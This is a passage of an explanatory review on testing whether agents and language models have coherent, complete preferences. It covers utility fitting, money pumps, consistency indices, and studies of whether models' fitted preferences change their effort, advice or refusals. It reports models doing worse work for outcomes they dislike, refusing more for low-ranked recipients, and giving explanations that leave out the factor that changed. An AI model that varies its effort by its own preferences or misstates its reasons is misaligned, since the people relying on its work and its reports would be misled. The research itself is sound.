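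Each change of five balls is a small improvement, so someone who is indifferent when the known urn offers a 40% chance of winning should prefer that urn at 45%. A person who assigns the unknown urn a single value should therefore choose the indifference option at most once. Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% chose it at least twice, most of them in consecutive questions.

Cettolin and Riedl tested several other explanations. If the pattern came from mistakes between options of similar value, it should also appear when a sure €7.50 replaces the unknown urn, but only about 10% of 40 people then used the indifference option more than once. Distorted perception of probabilities could explain the pattern only if people barely distinguished neighbouring probabilities, and separate lottery questions showed this for only three of the 17 people who had used the option repeatedly. Raising the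 unknown urn's prize to €20 moved the range of undecided answers towards higher chances of winning, as would be expected if people lacked a preference in that range.

The experiment is good evidence that people can lack a preference when they don't know the probabilities. It gives much less support for missing preferences in the vNM setting, where the probabilities are known. The version with a sure payment was closest to that setting, and people rarely seemed undecided in that version. But a sure sum and a simple bet may be easy to compare, and people could lack a preference more often when the lotteries are more complicated.

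Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, used lotteries with known probabilities, some of them hard to compare. One question offered a choice between a lottery with a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and a 25% chance of paying 77, and a lottery with a 50% chance each of paying 16 or 94. They asked 80 students each question several times and based the main payment on one randomly selected answer.

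When other questions separated the repetitions of a question, 90% of the students changed at least one answer. When the experimenters told them that they would see the same question three times in a row, 71% still changed at least one. When students could pay one token, worth five cents, to have a computerised coin toss choose for them, 29% did so at least once. Nearly all of this variation occurred in the hard questions.

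Most of the students who gave different answers to three identical questions in a row said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. Changing moods are a poor explanation for those differences, though they could explain the 23% of students whose answers varied only when the repetitions were far apart. Indifference doesn't explain why anyone would pay for a coin flip to decide between the lotteries, since an indifferent person could pick either one for free.

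A person with complete preferences can want to hedge if their preferences violate independence. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss between two lotteries to each of the lotteries, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. Someone who pays for the toss therefore isn't vNM-coherent, but we can't tell from this whether completeness or independence has failed. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, survey similar evidence and relate it to both kinds of model. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the variation and found it was related to conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes.

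### Distinguishing hedging from a gap

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. In each of 12 rounds, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and they could split the bet between the shapes. For each shape, they also stated the known chance of winning that they considered as good as a bet on that shape. They could give a range instead of a single number. If the experimenters then drew a chance within that range, a fair coin toss decided whether the person got the bet or a lottery with that chance.

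Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. Offered a lottery with a 55% chance of winning, they instead accept a coin toss between that lottery and the left-hand bet, and they do the same with the right-hand bet. If their preferences are complete, they must find each toss at least as good as the lottery. If they also like hedging, they must find an even mixture of the two tosses at least as good too. But that mixture gives them the lottery half the time and a bet on a random shape the other half, which wins 50% of the time. Its overall chance of winning is 52.5%, which is worse than 55%. Someone with incomplete preferences avoids the contradiction, because accepting a toss does not imply that they rank it at least as high as the lottery.

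Halevy and colleagues derived tests from weaker assumptions than these. People divided their bets in 63% of rounds. Their choices fitted indifference in 32% of those rounds, complete preferences with a liking for hedging in 38%, and neither in 30%. The researchers attribute the last group mainly to incomplete preferences. They regard the 30% as a lower bound, since behaviour that fits complete preferences can also come from incomplete ones.

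A comparison between two of the rounds supports their interpretation. People found it about equally hard to identify the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles, with 58% and 55% betting correctly. For the squares, half stated exactly 50% for both bets, as an indifferent person would. Only 18% did so for the rectangles, and 54% gave at least one range. Rectangles differ in both height and width, so people may have had conflicting reasons instead of a close comparison on one scale. Everyone presumably wanted to win, so the uncertainty was again about beliefs, and the experiment can't show how common missing preferences are between outcomes such as the egg and the album.

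### Whether a gap can cost the agent anything

If gaps always led to losses, a tester could detect them by offering trades. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested such a series of trades, called a money pump, in 1997. Suppose an agent with a gap between an egg and an album has the egg and a dollar. It may swap both for the album, then swap the album for an egg without the dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but the agent has lost a dollar.

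Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps either. It can follow a rule never to choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, it will refuse the plain egg and keep the album. Since it does not prefer the plain egg to the album, refusing does not leave it with an option it considers worse.

He argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then faces a choice between B and C. At least one of these must be no worse than A, or the agent would have kept A. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if it excluded B as worse than A when the agent preferred B to C. But by transitivity, C would then also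 be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned A down.

Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. The complete class theorem, which people also cite for this claim, does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four vNM axioms in 2022. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, the other three rest on an unsupported premise.

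One commenter objected that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a theorem based on avoiding money pumps. If an agent assigns a price to every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can profit by taking it through a series of switches back to where it started, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that an agent without cyclic preferences isn't necessarily an expected-utility maximiser. Someone who demands $5 to swap the egg for the album and $5 to swap back can't be exploited through these swaps, yet isn't indifferent between the two items.

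The commenter also argued that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, since plain-English summaries often leave out assumptions such as completeness. The commenter added that others had already questioned whether agents must have preferences at all. Thornley answered that writers who meant to assume completeness could easily have said so. In the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Thornley's central point, that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses, survives these objections, but it does not establish that real agents will follow the rule.

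Avoiding losses is therefore weak evidence of complete preferences. An agent that follows Thornley's rule may never lose anything, however many trades a tester offers. In the example, its choices even fit a utility function that ranks the album above both eggs. But the rule requires memory, so a language model that starts every conversation afresh could swap the egg and dollar for the album in one conversation and the album for a plain egg in another.

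### Testing an AI system for gaps

A test for gaps in an AI system's preferences needs to let the system answer "no preference", as one of Khan and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o did. The question should state what happens after that answer, for example that a coin toss will decide. Otherwise the system may treat "no preference" as a way of declining to answer. The answer alone can't distinguish a gap from indifference, so the tester also needs to offer small improvements to each option.

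A second way to test for a missing preference is to give the system a default option that it can keep or swap for another. This test doesn't rely on what the system says about its preferences. In the economist Truman Bewley's model of incomplete preferences, which Halevy and colleagues adapted, an agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. The table shows what four kinds of agent would do if each improvement is small. A plus sign marks the improved option.

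| Has | Is offered | Indifferent between A and B | Prefers A to B | Has a gap and keeps the default | Always keeps the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | swaps | swaps | swaps | keeps |
| A | B+ | swaps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| B | A+ | swaps | swaps | keeps | keeps |

The first row is needed to rule out a general reluctance to swap. The tester should also vary the size of the improvements, since a missing preference may appear when one option becomes much better. In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, for example, most of the undecided answers came when the known urn offered between a 35% and a 50% chance of winning.

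Finally, the tester should ask some questions in separate conversations and others as a sequence of trades in one conversation. If a system sometimes swaps the album for a plain egg in a fresh conversation, but never after giving up an egg plus a dollar, it may be following a rule like Thornley's.

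## How many choices, and how small a departure, would be enough

A test's power is its chance of detecting a departure from the axioms when there is one. Detecting a missing preference can take thousands of trials, but a long test is not necessarily powerful, because power also depends on which questions the tester asks and on how the agent departs from the axioms.

### Measuring a utility without testing the axioms

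Suppose a tester wants to find the holidaymaker's utility for Bangkok, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The tester first offers a choice between Bangkok and a lottery with a 50% chance of Cardiff and a 50% chance of Amsterdam. If the holidaymaker takes Bangkok, its utility is above 0.5, and the tester raises the chance of Cardiff to 75% in the next question. If not, the tester lowers it to 25%. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers locate the utility to within 1/1,024.

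Each of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers ends in a different range, so an expected-utility maximiser could have given any of them. The procedure measures a utility but has no power to test the axioms, because every question falls inside the range that the earlier answers left open. If the tester had fixed ten different chances in advance, only 11 of the 1,024 sets of answers would have been consistent with expected utility. For example, an agent that takes Bangkok over a 60% chance of Cardiff would also have to take Bangkok over a 40% chance of Cardiff.

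Even the fixed list would miss some departures. Take the agent from the discussion of preference reversals, which squares the chance of each step up in payoff and so violates independence. If Bangkok is worth 0.57 to it, it takes Bangkok over any chance of Cardiff below about 75.5%, because 0.755² is 0.57. An expected-utility maximiser with a utility of 0.755 for Bangkok would answer every question of this form in the same way. A different kind of question separates the two agents:

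| | Coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff | 85% chance of Cardiff, otherwise Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the expected-utility maximiser | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Value to the agent that squares chances | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The first agent takes the coin toss and the second takes the 85% chance. Questions like this give a test power because the axioms and the agent's earlier choices already determine the answers. An agent that answers at random gets each one right half the time, so it would get at least one of ten wrong 99.9% of the time.

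Mazeika and colleagues searched for outcomes with close utilities in a way that resembled the bisection, so the pairs they held out tested the fitted utilities better.

### New prizes in every question

Some researchers draw lotteries at random so that their own expectations can't influence the questions. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes come from a continuous range, this method has no power to test expected utility, because with probability one the agent's answers will be consistent with it, whatever they are and however many questions there are.

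If no prize appears in more than one question, any set of answers is consistent with the axioms. Suppose one question offers a choice between $17.32 for certain and a 60% chance of $28.94 with $3.15 otherwise, and no other question uses any of these amounts. Whichever option the agent picks, an analyst can assign the three amounts utilities that fit the answer without affecting any other question. Real experiments round their prizes, so repeats can occur, but they may be too rare to reveal a violation.

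The largest collection of choices between lotteries, choices13k, used randomly drawn prizes. Lim and Strzalecki kept only its questions about simple lotteries with stated probabilities and no feedback, which left 4,741 people who had answered at least two of them. Each person had answered every question five times, and Lim and Strzalecki counted the more frequent answer as the person's choice.

| Requirement | People who could have failed | People who failed |
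|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility, and more money is better | 2,035 | 414 |
| The same, and the person is risk-averse | 4,335 | 1,791 |

The extra requirements give the test some power because they link the utilities of different prizes. But even with them, the data can't reveal the choices that Allais described, which violate expected utility whether or not the agent likes money.

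Most of the records were also short, with 3,185 of the 4,741 people having answered only two of the questions. When the test required that more money be better, 7% of those people failed, compared with 15% of people who had answered four questions. Noise probably explains some of the failures. When Lim and Strzalecki used only questions that a person had answered the same way all five times, the failure rate fell from 20% to 9% (92 of the 1,024 people who could have failed).

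Lim and Strzalecki ask how a machine-learning model trained on such data could distinguish expected utility from other theories if the data can't. The model could assume that utility changes smoothly with money. Then $17.32 and $17.40 must have nearly the same utility, and the answers to questions with similar prizes constrain one another. The conclusion would depend on that assumption as well as the answers.

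### The number of questions needed

A theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of choices it can fit no matter how the agent chooses. *Recovering utility* (2023) applies this measure of complexity, which comes from machine learning, to preferences. Economists know the VC dimension of very few of their models. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) cites work by Basu and Echenique on choice under uncertainty as an exception.

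When each question offers two lotteries over the same m outcomes, the differences between their probabilities sum to zero, so at most m − 1 questions can have linearly independent lists of differences. Any list of m or more questions, fixed in advance, therefore has at least one set of answers that no expected-utility maximiser could give. The limit of m − 1 is two questions for three holidays and 499 for 500 outcomes. If every question introduces new prizes, the limit grows at least as fast as the number of questions.

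Asking one question more than the limit gives the test very little power, because there may be only a few sets of answers that fail. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that an agent answering by coin toss has an even chance of failing after 2(m − 1) questions, where m is the number of outcomes, if the questions have no special relationship to one another. That is four questions for three outcomes and 998 for 500. Careful design can reduce this to two questions, however many outcomes there are, if they are built like Allais's, so that the difference in probabilities between the options is the same in both.

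A finite VC dimension also helps with learning an agent's utilities. Given enough randomly drawn questions, a utility function that fits the answers well should predict answers to new questions from the same source about equally well, though it might not predict answers to other kinds of question.

### Measuring the size of a failure

Hardly anyone's choices from budgets are perfectly consistent, so researchers usually report how far a person's choices are from consistency. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. It is the largest fraction by which an analyst can multiply every budget and leave no violations of GARP, the condition for some utility function to fit the choices.

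The shopper who violated GARP with bread and milk spent $10 each week when the other week's bundle would have cost $8. If the analyst shrinks both budgets to $8, neither purchase reveals a strict preference over the other bundle, and the conflict disappears. Any smaller reduction leaves the conflict in place, so the shopper's CCEI is 0.8.

For such a shopper, there is some utility function under which no bundle more than 20% cheaper than the chosen one would have been better. Researchers often describe this as wasting 20% of the budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that "waste" implies the shopper could have been equally well off for less money. No utility function fits the shopper's choices, so they provide no measure of how well off the shopper was. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's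 Efficiency Index*, defend the index on the first reading and point out that it is easy to calculate for narrower theories too.

A more serious weakness is that the CCEI reflects only the smallest budget cut needed to break each cycle. Suppose another shopper buys 4 loaves and 8 bottles of milk when bread costs 50 cents and milk $1, then 10 loaves and no milk when the prices are reversed. Both purchases cost $10. The second bundle would have cost only $5 the first time, and the first bundle would have cost $8 the second time. Shrinking the budgets by 20% breaks the cycle by removing one of the two conflicting preferences, so this shopper also scores 0.8.

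The money pump index, which Echenique and two colleagues proposed in 2011, distinguishes the two shoppers. A trader could buy each bundle at the prices that make it cheaper and sell it to the shopper for $10. With the second shopper, the trader makes $5 on one bundle and $2 on the other, or 35% of the $20 the shopper spends. With the first shopper, the trader makes $4, or 20%.

Neither the CCEI nor the money pump index always gives a better score to the agent with more stable tastes. In one of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten and Bob alternates, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. In another example, the CCEI rises as an agent's two sets of tastes become more different. Echenique notes that the money pump index has a similar problem.

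The CCEI can also equal 1 for a record that violates GARP, if one of the bundles in the cycle cost exactly as much as the agent spent. Andrews proves that this almost never happens when the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget. Random prizes remove the test's power, but random prices don't, because the same goods appear in every budget. The money pump index doesn't share the CCEI's flaw, but it can jump when an agent's choices change slightly, which Andrews considers a drawback for training language models. Echenique recommends reporting several measures together.

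### Comparing agents with random choosers

A score of 0.95 means little unless we know how easily an agent without stable preferences could reach it. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking this with simulated agents that pick a bundle at random from each budget. If most of these agents pass a test, the test has little power.

The economist Reinhard Selten scored a theory by subtracting the random agents' pass rate from the real agents' pass rate. A theory that fits 80% of people and 75% of random agents scores 5 points, while one that fits 50% of people and no random agents scores 50.

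The result depends on how the simulated agents choose. In a two-good experiment with 50 purchases per person, Polisson and colleagues found that random choices satisfying GARP had effectively no chance of also fitting expected utility. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that chose at random but never violated dominance. With two goods, more than 80% of these agents scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with just over 20% with three goods. At that threshold, a two-good experiment is therefore a weak test of expected utility against other theories that respect dominance.

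Testing with random agents can also make two sets of budgets look equally powerful when they are not. In another of Echenique's examples, an agent choosing among goods A, B and C spends nearly everything on B, then nearly everything on C. If C is cheap the first time and B is cheap the second time, the agent's CCEI is about 0.2. If A is cheap the second time instead, the agent commits no violation. Random agents would do equally well in both cases, because the two sets of prices differ only in how the goods are labelled.

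### GPT-3.5's near-perfect score

An early test of a language model shows why a high score needs such a comparison. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave four sets of 25 tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods. Each set used a different pair: two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to somebody else, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each set 100 times, for a total of 10,000 tasks.

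According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's average CCEI was above 0.997 for all four kinds of goods. The model scored higher than people did in a parallel experiment with 347 participants.

Very simple rules can score even higher. An agent that put 50 points on each good every time, without reading the prices, would score exactly 1, because its choices would maximize a utility equal to the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. An agent that always spent everything on the cheaper good would also score 1. The CCEI alone can't distinguish such rules from considered trade-offs between the goods.

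GPT-3.5's score also depended on the format. It fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. It also fell when they offered 11 bundles from each budget instead of letting the model divide its points freely. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models expert roles, such as "economist", substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. The score of 0.997 is therefore good evidence about GPT-3.5's answers in one format, but weak evidence of stable preferences. Because GARP does not test expected utility, the score is not evidence that GPT-3.5 maximizes it.

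### Fifty choices among three assets

Dembo and colleagues ran a much more demanding test on 168 students at two Californian universities. Each student made 50 choices, each time dividing a budget among three assets whose prices varied from choice to choice. One of three equally likely events determined which asset paid out, and the computer selected one of the 50 choices for real payment.

The researchers calculated three scores for each student. The first is the ordinary CCEI. The second measures how much of each budget the analyst can keep if the utility function must also respect dominance, and the third measures how much the analyst can keep if the function must have the expected-utility form. Because the three events were equally likely, a student violated dominance by buying more of one asset than of a cheaper one, as in the earlier example of claims on a coin toss.

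| The student's choices fit | Perfectly | With a score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Some utility function that respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

The average score was 0.875 for dominance and 0.852 for expected utility. Most of the average shortfall from 1 therefore arose before the researchers required independence. For 85.1% of students, the shortfall for dominance was larger than the further drop from dominance to expected utility. Dembo and colleagues conclude that people violate ordering (completeness and transitivity) or dominance, or both, more severely than they violate independence. This is a problem for the best-known alternatives to expected utility, which relax independence and keep the other conditions.

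The comparison may understate violations of independence. Suppose a student makes mistakes, and the analyst has to shrink the budgets by 12% before the choices satisfy dominance. That reduction also removes any violation of independence that a 10% reduction would remove, so the student's scores for dominance and expected utility can be identical. They were identical for 65 of the 168 students.

Dembo and colleagues partly address this by simulating agents that chose at random but had dominance scores similar to the students'. The students came closer to expected utility than these agents did. Among those with dominance scores above 0.95, the shortfall from a perfect dominance score was larger than the further drop to the expected utility score for 65.5% of students and 4.2% of simulated agents. For scores between 0.8 and 0.85, it was larger for all the students and nearly all the simulated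 agents, so the comparison provides little information about the least consistent students.

A separate analysis of the same choices by Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay, which Dembo and colleagues cite, provides better support. Expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in the choices, and more flexible theories captured 85.2%. This result does not depend on shrinking budgets.

Each event in the experiment had a one-in-three chance, so the experiment did not include the small probabilities that often appear in Allais-style questions. Its results therefore don't rule out frequent violations of independence in those questions. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the three scores to choices with unknown probabilities.

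### Why two goods are not enough

The third asset also helped to separate two kinds of failure that look the same with two goods. Suppose a shopper has $2 a day and buys one item each day:

| | Bread | Milk | Eggs | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | Bread |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | Milk |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | Eggs |

On Monday the shopper chose bread over milk and couldn't afford eggs. On Tuesday they chose milk over eggs, and on Wednesday eggs over bread. The three choices form a cycle, but no two of them conflict. The shopper could have a preference between every pair of bundles, so completeness may hold even though transitivity fails.

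In an experiment with two goods, no violation of GARP can be attributed to intransitivity alone. The economist Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that every violation with two goods includes a direct reversal, in which the agent buys one bundle when a second is affordable and buys the second when the first is affordable, with money left over in at least one case. Complete preferences rule out direct reversals even if they are intransitive.

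With three assets, the students could have produced cycles without direct reversals, but all 141 who violated GARP made at least one direct reversal. For all but four of the 168 students, removing the reversals required the same reduction in budgets as removing every cycle. Theories with complete but intransitive preferences, such as those based on regret, therefore can't explain these records. A slip or a change of taste can also produce a direct reversal, so the reversals don't show that the students had preferential gaps.

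### Who sets the threshold, and for what purpose

The share of these students who count as consistent with some utility function rises from 16.1% at a threshold of 1 to 63.1% at 0.95. Echenique recounts that Varian suggested 0.95 in 1993 for "sentimental reasons", because it was familiar from statistical significance, and that Varian acknowledged the number had no real basis. Cherchye and colleagues have since proposed a statistical test of whether the data contradict the assumption that a person chooses at random.

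A fixed threshold also becomes harder to reach as the number of choices grows, because adding choices can lower a CCEI but never raise it. The students' average dominance score was 0.908 on random halves of their 50 choices and 0.875 on all of them. A tester can easily give a language model thousands of budgets, so a threshold borrowed from experiments with 25 or 50 choices would be much stricter for the model than it was for people.

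The right threshold depends on what the result is for. An economist who wants to predict spending may accept many small violations if the fitted utilities predict new choices well. A company that lets an AI system trade on its behalf needs to know how much the system could lose. If a trader could extract 1% of what the system spends, the loss would be $1 on a $100 grocery order but $10 million on $1 billion of investments. A single real violation is enough to refute the claim that the system is vNM-coherent.

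A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the scores could call almost any system consistent. The tester should therefore publish the threshold and the number of choices in advance, along with the pass rates of random agents and of agents with a plausible fault. Readers would then know, for example, that more than 80% of random agents that respect dominance would pass a two-good test of expected utility with a threshold of 0.9.

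## What a fitted utility function says about an AI system's conduct

If an AI system passes a consistency test, its developer might announce that the system has a utility function. This could mean any of three things. For example, the holidaymaker's utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff.

| Claim about the utilities | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| They summarise the recorded choices | The record passes an exact test, or comes close on a stated measure |
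| They predict new choices of the same kind | High held-out accuracy |
| They guide what the holidaymaker does | The holidaymaker takes more trouble to get to Cardiff than to Amsterdam |

A utility function over whole histories can fit any record of behaviour, but it predicts nothing. Utilities can also predict answers to a questionnaire very well even if the preferences they describe affect nothing else the agent does. The holidaymaker might pick Cardiff on every form, yet study no harder for an exam when the prize is a trip to Cardiff than when it is a trip to Amsterdam.

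There is good evidence that the utilities Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models predict the models' choices. Their conclusion that the models have value systems suggests that these utilities also guide the models' conduct, and showing that requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman looked for that evidence in seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They fitted four sets of utilities to each model's forced choices. One set covered saving the lives of people of various religions, another saving people of various nationalities, a third saving animals of various species, and the fourth government policies. The 28 sets predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum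 of 0.889.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared pairs of entries on the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promise.

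Three further comparisons checked whether anything in the prompt could change the quality of the writing. One added a plea to try as hard as possible. Another called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The last compared a competition that promised to fund something harmful with one that had no prize. The table shows how often the panel preferred the entry named at the top of each column, excluding ties.

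| Task | Preferred outcome (against dispreferred) | Plea for effort (against none) | "World-class" (against "skilled") | Harmful outcome (against no prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 50.2% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 40.8% |
| Grant abstracts | 53.8% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Failure reports | 52.7% | 80.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| Translations | 47.9% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| All tasks | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

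The 95% confidence interval for the effect of preferred outcomes was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was small. After correction for multiple comparisons, preferred outcomes improved the writing in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved it in 25.

If utilities drove effort, a larger gap in utility between the two prizes should have made a larger difference to the writing. In their paper's appendix, Zhou and Ackerman estimate that each extra unit of that gap raised the preferred side's win rate by 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 3.2), after adjusting for model, task and type of outcome. The main text gives a slope of 0.4 points (−1.2 to 2.0).

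Both intervals include zero, but they don't rule out an effect at the extremes. The differences in utility ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units, so a slope of 3.2 points per unit would add more than 12 points between the smallest and the largest. The win rate was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of pairs with the largest differences. The researchers found that this came entirely from the policy outcomes and seemed to reflect worse work for disliked policies, not better work for favoured ones.

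### Objections to the experiment

One objection is that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The researchers reply that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. They also report that models that reasoned before answering rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning. But a model can react to the mention of a bioweapon without believing that anyone will build one, and it can doubt a story without writing that down.

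The researchers chose the harmful outcomes without reference to any model's ranking, but most models would presumably rank them near the bottom. The worse writing could therefore mean that preferences do affect effort, though only for outcomes the model strongly disfavours. Training to avoid harmful requests would explain it equally well.

Another objection is that the models may already have been writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman answer this by comparing entries written for preferred outcomes with ordinary entries, which had lost easily to entries written after a plea for effort. The entries for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time, so the models had room to improve and didn't use it. An agent with no reason to limit its effort would do its best for any prize it valued, and would write as well to save one cockroach as to save 60 people. But that can't explain the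 results either, because urging such an agent to try harder would make no difference.

The reply works only for these four tasks. The researchers had first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where a strong plea for effort did not raise scores. We can learn little from a prize that makes no difference on tests like those. The plea may also have worked as an instruction about style. For example, it made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports.

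A third objection is that developers train models to produce good work whatever is at stake, which could break an earlier link between preference and effort. The researchers agree that testing models without this training would be interesting, but see no reason to expect such models to act on their preferences more. The question stays open until someone runs the experiment, and the answer matters for safety. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, point out that if training for helpfulness suppresses preferences, they could re-emerge in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. If the preferences are only shallow associations, they may never have much effect.

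### Advice, choices and work

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found that preferences predicted some behaviours much better than others. They measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models over 72 donation recipients, then gave the models other tasks in separate conversations. When a simulated user asked where to donate, the advice closely followed the model's ranking (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). All five models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

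The preferences had much less effect on the models' work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. Tests on longer tasks that required tools found no effect, but they used only ten recipients and could have missed a small one.

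"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, so utilities fitted to one should predict answers to the other. Working harder for a preferred recipient is a different kind of behaviour, which is consistent with the null result for writing.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, seem at first to show the opposite. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do different tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose one of two tasks to carry out. When a model picked the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. Models also performed better on tasks they had rated highly.

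But the researchers stopped each model after it had chosen a task and before it started work, so this part of the study only compares the model's answers with each other. The link with quality comes from comparing different tasks, and a model may rate a task low because it expects to do it badly, as with counting to a billion. When Nahum and colleagues varied only the encouragement for the same task, the results were closer to those of Zhou and Ackerman. Promising a $1,000 reward made models more likely to choose a task, but encouraging prompts had mixed effects on the work itself. Telling a model that a task was pointless reliably made the work worse.

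Games provide another test, because a player's moves determine what everyone receives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games, when players have no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

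### Stated principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in particular cases. GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it steered an imaginary car into one person to spare five. When the car would hit two people instead of one, the model refused to swerve. In another case, it chose the more attractive partner when playing Peter and the richer one when playing Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, which the researchers had changed.

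The chance of following a principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash between the general question and the particular cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Some of these gaps are not contradictions, since a person can consistently accept sacrificing one life for five and reject sacrificing two. The general question about partners was also about what people prioritise, not what the model would choose. The study is stronger evidence that a model's stated principles poorly predict its choices than that its choices conflict with each other. Every case was a hypothetical forced choice, so even the "revealed" preferences are answers to questions.

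### Consistent goals can be bad ones

The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences relate to each other, not which outcomes it prefers. If a utility function u fits a set of strict choices, then −u fits the choices of an agent that picks the other option every time, and both sets of choices satisfy the axioms. For example, a hospital administrator who allocated the whole budget to save as few lives as possible could satisfy all four axioms.

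A system that fails a test of the axioms can still be harmful. A trading program with cyclic preferences among three shares could still defraud every client, because a cycle in one set of options doesn't prevent a stable and harmful preference in another. The inconsistency itself can also do damage, for example if an agent approves a medicine in the morning and withdraws it in the afternoon.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude from their null result that "seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern". That is reasonable for writing tasks, but other tasks require a model to choose between options. If a model ranks lives by nationality and someone asks it whom to help first, it could do harm just by answering according to that ranking. The donation study suggests that its advice could follow its ranking closely.

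### A utility function for one task

A more modest approach is to fit a utility function to one stated set of options in one context. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis. They gave a model facts about a patient and asked for the probability of an illness. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. If the model's probability is p, the expected costs are:

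- **Diagnose:** (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- **Rule out:** p × the cost of a missed illness
- **Defer:** a fixed cost

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. The model should rule out the illness when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. The researchers estimated the penalties that best explained the model's decisions, assuming logit noise.

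In tests of four models in May 2026, the fitted costs matched between 61% (Llama 4 Scout) and 82% (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) of decisions. The costs the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 58%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers scored them on the same decisions used for fitting, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 82% against 24%.

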